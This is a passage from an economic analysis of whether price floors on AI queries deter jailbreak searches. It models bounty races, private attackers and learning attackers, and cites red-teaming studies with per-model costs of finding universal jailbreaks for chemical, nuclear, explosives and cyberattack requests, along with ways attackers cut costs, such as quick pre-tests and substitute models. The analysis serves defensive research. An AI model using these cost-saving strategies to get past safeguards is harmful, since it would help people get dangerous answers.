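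| Price per query | Queries sent | Total fees | Chance that someone finds a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 500,000 | $50,000 | almost 100% |
| $1 | 49,700 | $49,700 | 99% |
| $2 | 22,300 | $44,600 | 89% |
| $4 | 4,600 | $18,600 | 37% |
| $5 | 0 | $0 | 0% |

As with spam, a tenfold increase in price removes about 90 percent of the queries but barely changes the chance of success. That chance falls substantially only when the price approaches the break-even price of $5.

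This can happen even if the testers send their queries at different times, but only if they don't know each other's results. Suppose each tester works until they find a jailbreak and only then learns whether they were first. Each spends $1,000 on average, so 50 testers together spend as much as the bounty is worth, and they again send 500,000 queries in total.

If the organiser instead announced the first success immediately and everyone stopped, the search would take 10,000 queries on average, however many people joined. The testers would together pay $1,000 on average and have an expected profit of $49,000 to share. Extra testers would speed up the search and shrink each person's share.

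Spam bots are in the first situation, since they learn the result only after paying for their probes. Bounty testers may be in it too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings and communications, so a tester is unlikely to hear about a rival's success from the rival.

In a public game in November 2024, players paid a fee for each message they sent to Freysa, an AI agent instructed never to give away its money. The first player to persuade it to do so won the pool. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won $47,316. The fee rose from about $10 at the start to $449 for the last message.

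SourcePulse, which summarises the game's published code, gives a starting pool of $3,000, with 70 percent of each fee added to it. Bitcoinist reported that the developers kept the other 30 percent. These figures imply that the players paid about $63,000 in fees, a third more than the prize, so as a group they clearly didn't make a profit. One game isn't enough to show what players should expect on average, and this pool grew as people paid into it, unlike a fixed bounty.

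A race to find a jailbreak first is the closest parallel to spam, and it is also the kind of search AI companies want. A price floor would reduce duplicated work, but the people paying it would be testers the company had invited to look for flaws.

### Private use

An attacker who wants a jailbreak for their own use doesn't need to be first. The jailbreak is then a non-rival prize, meaning one person's use of it leaves it available to others. In the example, each attacker expects to send 10,000 queries, pay $1,000 in fees and keep $49,000, even if a hundred attackers search separately and send a million queries in total.

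New attackers therefore keep entering until nobody else wants a jailbreak, not until profit reaches zero, so the total number of queries depends on the number of attackers, not on *V*/*c*. As with the lone attacker described earlier, a higher price cuts the profit without shortening the search. Each private attacker would keep $40,000 at $1 a query and $10,000 at $4. At $4, the bounty race in the table succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Private use is the least like spam of the cases considered here. A private attacker stops after one success and never pays for a search that a rival has already won.

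There may also be many jailbreaks to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite tests that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Such counts can exaggerate the number of separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues contrast a model with one weakness, which ten similar jailbreaks exploit, with a model that has ten independent weaknesses and is therefore cheaper to break. In the second model, an attacker who lost one jailbreak to a repair could still look for others.

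The blockchain model also assumes a steady supply of new chances to profit. Ordinary trades keep opening price gaps, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the profit available to bots grows roughly in line with the volume of those trades on Base, and faster than that on Arbitrum. After a bot profits from one gap, it has to search for the next. Someone who has a jailbreak can stop searching until the company repairs the flaw or withdraws the model.

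New prizes appear in batches, when companies release models or change their safeguards. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced that its biology bounty would cover only GPT-5.6 once testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. An old jailbreak may also still work on a new model. An attacker might search hard for a week and then send no probes for months, whereas spam continues for as long as people trade.

### Sharing, resale and repair

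Attackers can also share a jailbreak, so each has a reason to let someone else search for it. This reason is stronger when queries cost more. Suppose an attacker must choose between searching now and relying entirely on someone else to publish a jailbreak. At 10 cents a query, searching leaves an expected profit of $49,000, so waiting is better only if the attacker is more than 98 percent sure of getting a jailbreak for free. At $4, searching leaves only $10,000, so waiting is just as good if the chance of getting a free one is 20 percent.

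A price floor could therefore reduce the number of people searching, but one successful search can supply everyone. A group that shares the cost can also afford a much higher price. If ten attackers each value the jailbreak at $50,000, it is worth $500,000 to the group, which raises the break-even price from $5 to $50 a query.

Resale can have a similar effect, because the finder can sell the result of one search to many buyers. The effect is weaker if buyers share the jailbreak, since anyone with a copy can undercut the original seller. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher may have reason to sell on a black market if legitimate channels don't pay well. They also note that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X.

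Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to people who would never have searched for one, so it can do far more harm than the finder would have done alone. It also makes the company more likely to notice the jailbreak, and companies can usually fix the ones they know about, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A shared jailbreak therefore probably has more users but works for less time.

This limits how independent private users are of each other. If a jailbreak earns its owner $1,000 a day for 50 days, it is worth $50,000. If another user's carelessness leads to a repair after ten days, the jailbreak is worth only $10,000, and the break-even price falls from $5 to $1. More attackers can therefore reduce the profit for each. But they lose this money because the jailbreak stops working, not because they spend more on queries, so there is no reason to expect queries to increase until fees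 equal the value of the prize.

### Unequal competitors

Competition may leave the winner a profit if the competitors are unequal, even when only one person can win. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies competitions in which everyone pays for their efforts and only the winners get anything back. One model, the Tullock contest, works like the lottery described earlier. In another, the all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and the losers still pay their bids.

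Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, analyzed the case where bidders know how much each of them values the prize. If two or more bidders share the highest valuation, everyone's expected profit is zero and the bids add up, on average, to the value of the prize. If one bidder values the prize more than anyone else, that bidder's expected profit is the difference between the highest and second-highest valuations, and everyone else's is zero.

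Suppose a jailbreak is worth $50,000 to one competitor and $30,000 to another. The weaker competitor will never spend more than $30,000, so the stronger one has no need to either. Both vary their spending at random, because a rival could narrowly outbid anyone whose spending was predictable. The results are as follows:

| | Stronger competitor | Weaker competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | $50,000 | $30,000 |
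| Chance of staying out | 0% | 40% |
| Average spending | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| Chance of winning | 70% | 30% |
| Expected profit | $20,000 | $0 |

Together they spend $24,000, less than half what the prize is worth to the stronger competitor. A third person who valued the prize at less than $30,000 would stay out. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why few groups compete for political favours, and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth.

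Differences in skill have the same effect as differences in how much competitors value the jailbreak. If it is worth $50,000 to both competitors but one can make the same effort at half the cost, the more skilled competitor has an expected profit of $25,000 under Baye and colleagues' result. A second competitor with the same skill as the stronger one would be enough to remove that profit.

Jailbreak search involves more luck than an all-pay auction, since a novice might succeed on the first query. That makes it closer to a lottery, where the stronger competitor also keeps some profit, even if anyone can enter. Suppose the jailbreak is worth only $30,000 to each newcomer. Newcomers join until total spending reaches $30,000, at which point they break even. Someone who values the jailbreak at $50,000 would spend $12,000 of that total, win 40 percent of the time, and expect a profit of $8,000.

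Even among equal players, profit disappears at a rate that depends on how much extra spending improves the odds. Tullock's model measures this with an exponent, *R*, which is 1 in an ordinary lottery and extremely large in an all-pay auction. In *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, Higgins and colleagues argue that the zero-profit result makes sense only when *R* is between 1 and 2. When *R* is 1.5, three equal players together spend the full value of the prize. When *R* is 1, profit shrinks as more players join but never reaches zero.

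Spam bots may be unequal as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bots with better infrastructure or strategies may stay profitable. Mazorra and colleagues also use the all-pay auction, and predict from it that a bot with a higher valuation could keep some profit. They expect speed alone to matter less while bots are still guessing when an opportunity will appear.

A price floor doesn't necessarily reduce the stronger competitor's profit. If queries are everyone's only cost, doubling their price halves the number of queries in these contests but leaves each competitor's spending and expected profit unchanged. If experts rely more on their own time than novices do, a higher price can increase the experts' profit. Suppose the same amount of effort costs an expert $6, of which $1 is for queries, and costs a novice $10, all of it for queries. In an all-pay auction for $50,000, the expert's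 expected profit is $20,000. Doubling the price of queries raises their costs to $7 and $20, and the expert's expected profit to $32,500.

The number of prizes also affects who can profit. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* notes that with several identical prizes, the players who value them most can all make a profit, up to one player per prize. When attackers each want a jailbreak for private use, there are as many prizes as players, so nobody has to outbid anyone.

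### The cost of entering

The bots' zero-profit result also requires that newcomers can join freely. OpenAI's biology bounty doesn't meet this condition, because applicants must submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this may already be deterring capable testers.

Skill takes time to acquire, and the amount needed seems to be growing. Gray Swan, a company that runs prize contests for breaking AI safeguards, launched its public contest in 2024, when most targets were chatbots. The contest's best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that attacks on AI agents take much more technical expertise to set up, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to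 do this work. He still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, so newcomers can still enter the field, though they need time to learn.

A fixed cost can use up the profit without producing more queries. Consider the case where learning the necessary skills costs each tester $5,000 in the earlier bounty race, where everyone stops at the first success. At 10 cents a query, the testers have $49,000 left to share after paying for queries, enough for nine people to enter. At $1 a query, they have $40,000, enough for eight. The tenfold price increase keeps one person out, but the remaining eight still send an average of 10,000 queries between them.

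For a private attacker, the same $5,000 reduces expected profit from $49,000 to $44,000, regardless of how many others are searching. Attackers can reuse the skills on the next model, so those who have already paid this cost also have an advantage over newcomers.

### Risk and motives other than money

The model's bots are risk-neutral, meaning they maximize average profit regardless of how much it varies. This is reasonable for a bot that makes thousands of small bets, because good and bad luck tend to even out. But a search for one jailbreak is a single, larger bet. About 5 percent of searches in the example would take more than 30,000 queries, which would cost over $3,000 at 10 cents each and over $30,000 at $1 each.

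Some attackers would not take that risk, or would run out of money first, even if the search were profitable on average. *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) extended Tullock's contest to players who dislike risk and differ from one another, because economists had not settled how much of the prize large numbers of such players would use up in competing for it. The effect on a private attacker is clearer. Dislike of risk lowers the price at which they give up, so a minimum price could deter some people whose expected profit is still positive.

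Other attackers have goals other than money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe people who publish security flaws to gain attention, to retaliate against a company or to force a quick repair. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help it plan attacks and design explosives. For these attackers, *V* is the most they would spend, which may have little to do with what a jailbreak would sell for.

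People seeking attention may race to find a jailbreak much as they would for a bounty, because the first person to announce one usually gets most of the credit. For a group planning an attack, a jailbreak is worth the same whether or not others find it first. A higher price would affect the group's search only if it made the search cost more than the group was willing or able to pay.

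## How a single attacker's search responds to a higher price

An attacker who wants a jailbreak for private use needs each query to be worth its price, but doesn't need to outspend rivals. Whether a query is worth its price depends on what the attacker learns from the queries that fail, so the same price increase affects three kinds of attacker very differently. An attacker who already knows the odds learns nothing from a failure. One who doubts that a jailbreak exists becomes more doubtful with each failure, and one who has used up the easiest chances gains less from each further try.

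### When the attacker knows the odds

Suppose again that a jailbreak is worth $50,000 and each query has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding it. The attacker searches until success if the price per query is below *pV*, or $5, and never starts if it is higher.

Earlier failures don't change the odds that the next query will succeed, so even after 30,000 failures in a row the attacker has as much reason to continue as at the start. A minimum price below $5 therefore makes the search more expensive without shortening it or making success less likely.

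This rule is a simple case of a result from Weitzman's (1979) *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In his model, a searcher faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. Each box has a reservation price, which is the certain reward that the searcher would consider just as good as the chance to open the box. The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

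If a box contains either a prize worth *V* or nothing, its reservation price is *V* − *c*/*p*. A searcher who has found nothing yet opens the box only if that price is above zero, which again requires *c* to be below *pV*. When several boxes might hold the same prize, the searcher starts with the one with the best chance of success per dollar.

For an attacker, each box could be a different search method. A higher price per query most reduces the reservation price of methods that rarely work. Raising the price from 10 cents to $1 lowers the reservation price by $9,000 for a method that works once in 10,000 queries, but by only $90 for one that works once in 100.

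### When there may be no jailbreak to find

An attacker facing a newly guarded model may not know whether their method can break it at all. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it can. If it can, each query has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a jailbreak.

Each failure makes it a little less likely that there is anything to find. After *n* failures, the attacker's belief that a jailbreak exists is

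*q* = (1 − *p*)^*n* / ((1 − *p*)^*n* + 1).

This starts at 50 percent and falls below 5 percent after 30,000 failures. The next query succeeds with probability *q* × *p*, so the attacker stops when *q* × *p* × *V* has fallen to *c*. They only need to look one query ahead, because a query that isn't worth sending now will be worth even less after another failure. Solving for the number of queries gives a limit of approximately

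*N* = ln(*pV*/*c* − 1) / *p*,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Price per query | Gives up after | Average queries sent | Chance of finding an existing jailbreak | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 62,000 | 36,000 | 99.8% | $24,600 |
| $0.10 | 39,000 | 24,000 | 98% | $22,100 |
| $1 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 75% | $8,100 |
| $2 | 4,100 | 3,700 | 33% | $900 |
| $2.50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | $0 |

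The average is lower than the limit because some searches succeed early.

At $1 a query, the attacker stops after 14,000 queries, when their belief that a jailbreak exists has fallen to 20 percent. A search of that length would miss an existing jailbreak a quarter of the time. Raising the price from 1 cent to $1 reduces the maximum number of queries the attacker will send by 78 percent, but reduces the chance of finding an existing jailbreak by only a quarter.

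Doubt that a jailbreak exists also lowers the price above which the attacker won't start, from $5 to $2.50. An attacker who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that one exists won't start above 50 cents. At 10 cents, this attacker gives up after 17,000 queries instead of 39,000 and, if a jailbreak exists, finds it 82 percent of the time instead of 98 percent. The same minimum price would therefore deter attackers more at a company with a reputation for strong safeguards.

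Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, derive the same stopping rule for a firm that pays someone to work on a project that may be impossible. They point out that a more able worker should sometimes give up sooner, because each failure is stronger evidence that the project can't be done, even though each attempt is more likely to succeed.

The same is true of jailbreak search. At $1 a query, an attacker who starts with even odds that a jailbreak exists, and a 1-in-1,000 chance per query of finding it if it does, gives up after 3,900 queries. If a jailbreak exists, the attacker finds it 98 percent of the time. If better safeguards cut the chance per query to 1 in 10,000, the attacker persists for up to 14,000 queries and the success rate falls to 75 percent. At 1 in 20,000, the limit drops to 8,100 queries and the success rate to 33 percent, and at 1 in 40,000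 the attacker doesn't start. Strengthening safeguards can therefore increase the number of failed queries at first, so a company can't judge its safeguards by how many such queries it receives.

### When each further query adds less

Some attackers have many separate requests, or a single request whose difficulty they can't judge. The easy requests succeed within a few tries, so the later queries go mostly to hard ones, and success grows more and more slowly. One formula for this gives the chance of success after *N* queries as

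exp(−*aN*^(−*b*)).

A larger *a* lowers the chance of success on the first query, and a larger *b* makes the chance of failure shrink faster as the attacker sends more queries. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.3, the chance of success is 14 percent after one query, 37 percent after 10, about 60 percent after 100 and 78 percent after 1,000.

Suppose an answer is worth $100 and the attacker buys all the queries in one batch. The best batch size is the one at which another query would add exactly its own price to the expected winnings:

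*V* × exp(−*aN*^(−*b*)) × *abN*^(−*b*−1) = *c*.

| Price per query | Best number of queries | Chance of success | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 650 | 75% | $6.50 |
| $0.10 | 92 | 60% | $9.20 |
| $1 | 11 | 38% | $11 |
| $5 | 2 | 20% | $10 |

Raising the price per query from 1 cent to 10 cents cuts the number of queries by 86 percent, but the attacker's chance of success falls by only a fifth, from 75 to 60 percent. The attacker also spends more in total. The price would have to reach about $13.50 to stop the attacker from making even the first query.

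An attacker who sends queries one at a time can stop at the first success, so a long search costs less on average than its query limit suggests. At 1 cent per query, this attacker sets a limit of about 2,700 queries and succeeds 83 percent of the time. At 10 cents, the limit falls 91 percent to about 250 queries, and the chance of success falls 18 percent to 68 percent. These reductions are proportionally similar to those for the batch.

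### Why queries fall more than success

The next table compares the effects of two tenfold price increases. For the attacker in doubt, it shows the search limit and the chance of finding a jailbreak if one exists. For diminishing returns, it shows the batch.

| | Queries, 1 to 10 cents | Success, 1 to 10 cents | Queries, 10 cents to $1 | Success, 10 cents to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | no change | no change | no change | no change |
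| Doubt about existence | −37% | −2% | −64% | −23% |
| Diminishing returns | −86% | −20% | −88% | −37% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because its prize is $100 instead of $50,000, so the same price is a much larger share of the prize.

In the last two rows, the first queries add the most to the chance of success. When the price rises, the attacker drops the queries at the end of the search, which add the least. Halving such a search always reduces its chance of success by less than half. A company that measured deterrence by the fall in queries would therefore overestimate how many jailbreaks it had prevented.

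An attacker who knows the odds of success makes the same number of queries, and succeeds as often, at any price up to the break-even price, then stops searching above it. Across many attackers with different break-even prices, total queries and successes would fall more gradually, because a rising minimum price would exclude attackers one at a time.

### What studies of repeated attempts have found

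The formula for diminishing returns comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which found that it roughly described how average success against the leading models of the time rose with the number of attempts. The value of 0.3 for *b* is realistic for that period, since the paper's results for one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, imply about 0.28.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) later explained the shape of the curve in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that a given request has the same odds of success on every attempt, and that the average success rate grows slowly because it combines easy requests with very hard ones. An attacker who knows how hard their request is should therefore behave as in the first model, and either continue until they succeed or not start. Diminishing returns apply to an attacker who has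 many requests or doesn't know how hard theirs is.

The second kind of attacker learns from failure, much like the one who doubts that a jailbreak exists. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that they could predict average success after 1,000 attempts from only 100. They assumed that each request's chance of success per attempt follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for unknown probabilities with two parameters, α and β. After *n* failures, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to α/(α + β + *n*).

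An attacker who used this curve to decide when to stop would give up after about

*N* = α*V*/*c* − α − β

queries. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, and an answer worth $100. The attacker gives up after about 4,000 queries at 1 cent, 400 at 10 cents and 36 at $1, and succeeds 94, 85 and 61 percent of the time. The number of queries is almost inversely proportional to the price, as it is for spam bots. Spam bots stop because rivals have reduced their chance of winning, whereas this attacker stops because the failures suggest that the request is a hard one.

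Other studies disagree about how quickly failure becomes rare with repeated attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the failure rate falls slowly when an attack is weak relative to the model's safeguards, but exponentially when it is strong. In the exponential case, even the hardest requests have some minimum chance of success per attempt. The attacker then has no reason to stop as long as a query costs less than that minimum chance times the value of an answer, so a price floor below this level makes the search more expensive without deterring it.

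Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent, the counterpart of *b*, rises with the number of attempts. He suggests that the exponential pattern can appear simply because a test contains a limited number of requests, so the hardest one eventually determines the result. His experiments used only open models of moderate size, and it's unclear which pattern holds for the strongest commercial models. The difference matters for a price floor because an attacker has a reason to stop if the chance of success falls steadily, but not if it stays constant.

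A company could measure this on its own model without paying for a full search. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found they could forecast rare failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

All these curves depend on what counts as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeated attempts appeared to succeed on 100 percent of requests when any answer without signs of refusal counted as a success, but on 50 percent when another model assessed the answers. The attacker needs a useful answer, so counting useless ones overstates *p*. If only half of the apparent successes are useful, the break-even price for an attacker with known odds is $2.50 instead of $5. The attacker may also have to spend time or money checking which answers are right.

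### A precedent from password guessing

Security researchers have studied a similar problem with stolen passwords. Websites usually store passwords in scrambled form. A thief who steals the file of scrambled passwords can guess a password, scramble the guess and check whether it matches one in the file. The website can't block these guesses, but it can make each one more expensive by choosing a scrambling method that takes more computation.

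*On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (Blocki, Harsha and Zhou, 2020) models a thief who tries the most common passwords first and stops at the first success. As in the search models above, the thief also gives up if the next guess costs more than its expected return.

One study found that the password protection at Yahoo, Dropbox, LastPass and AshleyMadison required far too little computation per guess to make a rational thief give up on most passwords. LastPass's method took ten times as much computation as the minimum in the official US guidance of 2017. For passwords distributed like Yahoo's, the thief would never give up if a cracked password was worth more than the cost of about 22.5 million guesses. Yahoo passwords sold for roughly $1 each, so guesses would have had to cost more than about 4 cents per million to make the thief stop early.

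A large enough price increase could still deter an attacker. Blocki and colleagues calculated that password-scrambling methods that also need a lot of memory could keep the share of cracked passwords below 22.2 percent, while keeping honest users' login wait under a second. A tenfold increase may therefore have little effect while a much larger increase has a large one, depending on how far the starting price is from the attacker's break-even point.

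The thief can have a reason never to give up, because every account has a password and the fitted list of possible passwords is finite. Near the end of the list, each failed guess makes the remaining ones more likely to be right. An attacker who doubts that a jailbreak exists has no such assurance and eventually gives up at any price above zero. In the example above, each tenfold price cut adds only about 23,000 to 25,000 queries to the number the attacker will make before giving up. Cheap queries lengthen this search much less than they lengthen password guessing, but 39,000 queries are already enough to find a jailbreak 98 percent of the time if one exists.

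### Attackers who learn from each reply

In all three models, the most an attacker can learn from a failure is that success is less likely. But a reply may also help the attacker write a better next query. Biroli notes that his results don't describe attacks that improve step by step. The stopping rules above don't describe them either.

Weitzman warned that his rule could fail if opening one box revealed something about the others, because the searcher might then open a box to learn about the rest. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, later showed that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules. Under these rules, a searcher can still decide by comparing reservation prices, but has to update them with what it has learned so far.

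Suppose an attacker needs ten clues, and each takes an average of 1,000 queries to find. The whole search again averages 10,000 queries, so with a prize of $50,000 the attacker starts only if a query costs less than $5. Once the attacker has five clues, the expected number of remaining queries falls to 5,000 and the break-even price rises to $10. With nine clues, it is $50. This attacker will pay more per query as the search progresses, whereas the doubting attacker will pay less. A price of $6 would keep an attacker with no clues from starting, but one who already had five would finish the search.

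The effect is different if the attacker has a limited budget. With $1,000 to spend, doubling the price from 10 to 20 cents cuts the number of queries the attacker can afford from 10,000 to 5,000. An attacker with the same odds on every query then succeeds 39 percent of the time instead of 63 percent. The attacker who needs ten clues succeeds only 3 percent of the time instead of 54 percent, because 5,000 queries rarely produce all ten. A price floor could therefore be quite effective against attackers who have little money and learn gradually, if they can't get the clues from someone else.

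Defences can also slow an attacker's learning. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to watch for attempts to lead it towards a harmful answer over a conversation. The average success rate across seven kinds of attack fell from 74.9 to 14.5 percent, and each success took the attacker significantly more effort. If each success takes more queries, the same price per query adds more to the cost of a success.

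### Attackers who replace queries with thought

A price floor makes queries more expensive relative to the attacker's own time and computing power, so it encourages the attacker to prepare more before each query. For example, an attacker might choose between sending unprepared queries, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and spending $5 to prepare each query, which raises the chance to 1 in 100.

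| Price per query | Average cost without preparation | Average cost with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $100 | $501 |
| $0.10 | $1,000 | $510 |
| $1 | $10,000 | $600 |

Above about 5 cents a query, preparing first is cheaper than searching without preparation. The attacker then sends 100 queries on average instead of 10,000 and still finds the jailbreak. Further price increases make little difference to the total cost. If the jailbreak is worth $50,000, preparation raises the price at which the attacker gives up from $5 to $495 a query.

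Base's bots responded similarly when the network raised its minimum gas price. The market shifted towards bots that search on their own computers before they pay for a transaction. An attacker can do some of the searching on a different AI model. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that attacks developed on a substitute model can also work on the intended target, which reduces the attacker's costs. If the substitute runs on the attacker's own computers, the AI company's price floor doesn't apply to it.

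Combining methods can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In one 2024 experiment by Hughes and colleagues, adding a second technique reduced the attempts needed for a 74 percent success rate from 6,000 to 274. At the same price per query, the shorter search costs about 95 percent less, so the minimum price would have to be about 22 times as high for it to cost as much as the longer one.

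How far attackers can replace queries with preparation depends on how much preparation improves their odds. If spending $5 on each query raised the chance of success only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, a successful search would cost an average of $25,000 in preparation alone, and unprepared queries would remain cheaper at any price below $5. An attacker seeking a $50,000 prize would give up on unprepared queries at that same $5 price, so preparation would not keep the search worthwhile if the minimum price were higher.

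## What jailbreak searches cost and what a jailbreak is worth

A minimum price deters a well-funded attacker only if it makes the search cost more than the jailbreak is worth. On the models where researchers have found universal jailbreaks, the queries for one search usually cost a few hundred dollars, while rewards for comparable finds reach tens of thousands. The minimum would therefore have to be many times today's prices to deter a well-funded attacker, though a much lower one could stop an attacker with little money.

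### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues measured how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They prepared 1,500 candidates, each combining known techniques. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester picked the other 500.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Trying every candidate on every request would have taken over two million attempts across the four models, so testing had three stages. The first stage tried each candidate on eight requests per domain, and a candidate advanced only in the domains where it succeeded on at least half. The second stage used 24 new requests and again required success on half. The third used all 72, and a candidate counted as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of them.

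The table shows how many universal jailbreaks each search found and what it would cost an attacker to find one in each domain by random search.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Found among 500 expert candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost: chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
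| Cost: biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost: radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost: explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost: cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Someone picking candidates at random would try about 16 on Grok and about 56 on Gemini before finding a universal jailbreak, while someone picking as well as the expert would need one to three on either. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, even though the expert hadn't adapted them to any particular model.

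Newer models were not always harder to break. Timm and colleagues had tested Grok 4.3 two weeks earlier and found ten universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert's candidates. They found none for biology in Grok 4.5, but in every other domain it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

### How the test produces a dollar figure

The cost estimate is roughly the product of three numbers:

price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

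The first comes from the tokens used and the company's prices. The second depends on how many candidates work, after correcting for near-duplicates. The third depends on how the attacker tests the candidates.

Timm and colleagues assume a careful attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests each remaining candidate on 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time. The search ends when a candidate passes this longer test.

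Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal, and one in ten passes a quick first test of eight attempts. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, and the search costs about $88. Without the first test, every candidate would need 103 attempts, and the search would cost $515.

The measured difference is similar. The estimated cost is five to eleven times as high for an attacker who skips the quick test. For example, it is $719 instead of $102 for chemical requests on Grok, and about $6,200 instead of $581 for cyberattacks on Gemini. An attacker who has been skipping the test could therefore offset a fivefold price increase by adding it. An attacker who already uses it could save a little more by cutting it from eight requests to three, which lowers Gemini's median cost across the five domains from $393 to $285.

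FAR.AI also published a simpler average, its total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It is $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Grok in the cyberattack domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, compared with $206 in the table. The simpler average is lower partly because ten variations on one idea count as ten successes. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and it reports none for biology.

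### What the estimates leave out

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. Timm and colleagues used the equivalent limit in their cost formula. Testing twice as many candidates without success would have roughly doubled the bound, with no change in the model's safeguards. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no working jailbreak among these combinations.

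The bound also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues did not use methods that adapt to the model's replies, which would have been too expensive at this scale, but they note that such methods can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards. An adaptive search might therefore break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,200.

The cost formula is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. It leaves out the work of building them and the risk that the company bans the account. An attacker without the tools would face a higher cost, so the figures are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting what a given person would spend.

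Errors in grading probably push the estimates up slightly. People who checked 600 answers found that the automatic graders had missed 24 percent of the successes and counted 2 percent of the failures as successes. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, which makes the absence of biological jailbreaks somewhat less certain. The graders didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks may be worth less to an attacker than they appear.

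FAR.AI's figures also predate the strongest models on sale in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the newer ones, but it measures the chance that a single attempt gets a harmful answer, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. For biological weapons, the chance is 2.9 percent on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4 and 5.7 percent respectively. At these average rates, getting a harmful answer would take about 16 to 71 attempts, although hard requests would take more than easy ones.

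Robustness still varies widely between models. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attempts succeeded 0.3 percent of the time on the hardest model and 11.4 percent on the easiest. At those rates, an attacker would need about 330 attempts on the hardest model and nine on the easiest, a difference that affects the cost of a jailbreak more than a thirtyfold increase in the price per query would.

### Very long and very short searches

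*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the two long automated searches described earlier cost $330 for 660,000 queries and $210 for 800,000, or about 0.05 and 0.03 cents per query. At 0.6 cents per query, the earlier estimate for a refused question at Fable 5.2 rates, the same searches would cost $3,960 and $4,800. A minimum price of one cent per query would raise the totals to $6,600 and $8,000.

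Short searches are far less sensitive to a minimum price. *Break Me If You Can* compares several methods on eleven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, using public sets of harmful requests. Its own method took 7.9 queries per success, which would cost about 8 cents at one cent per query. The other methods took between 9.5 and 35.3. These totals include calls to any helper models, so the company under attack would receive fewer queries.

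Each short search produced only one harmful answer, but some attackers need only a few. An attacker with 20 questions, at eight queries each, would send 160 queries. At $1 a query, that would cost $160, while the 660,000-query search would cost $660,000. A price floor would give this attacker a strong reason to skip the universal jailbreak and work on one question at a time.

### The cost of expert time

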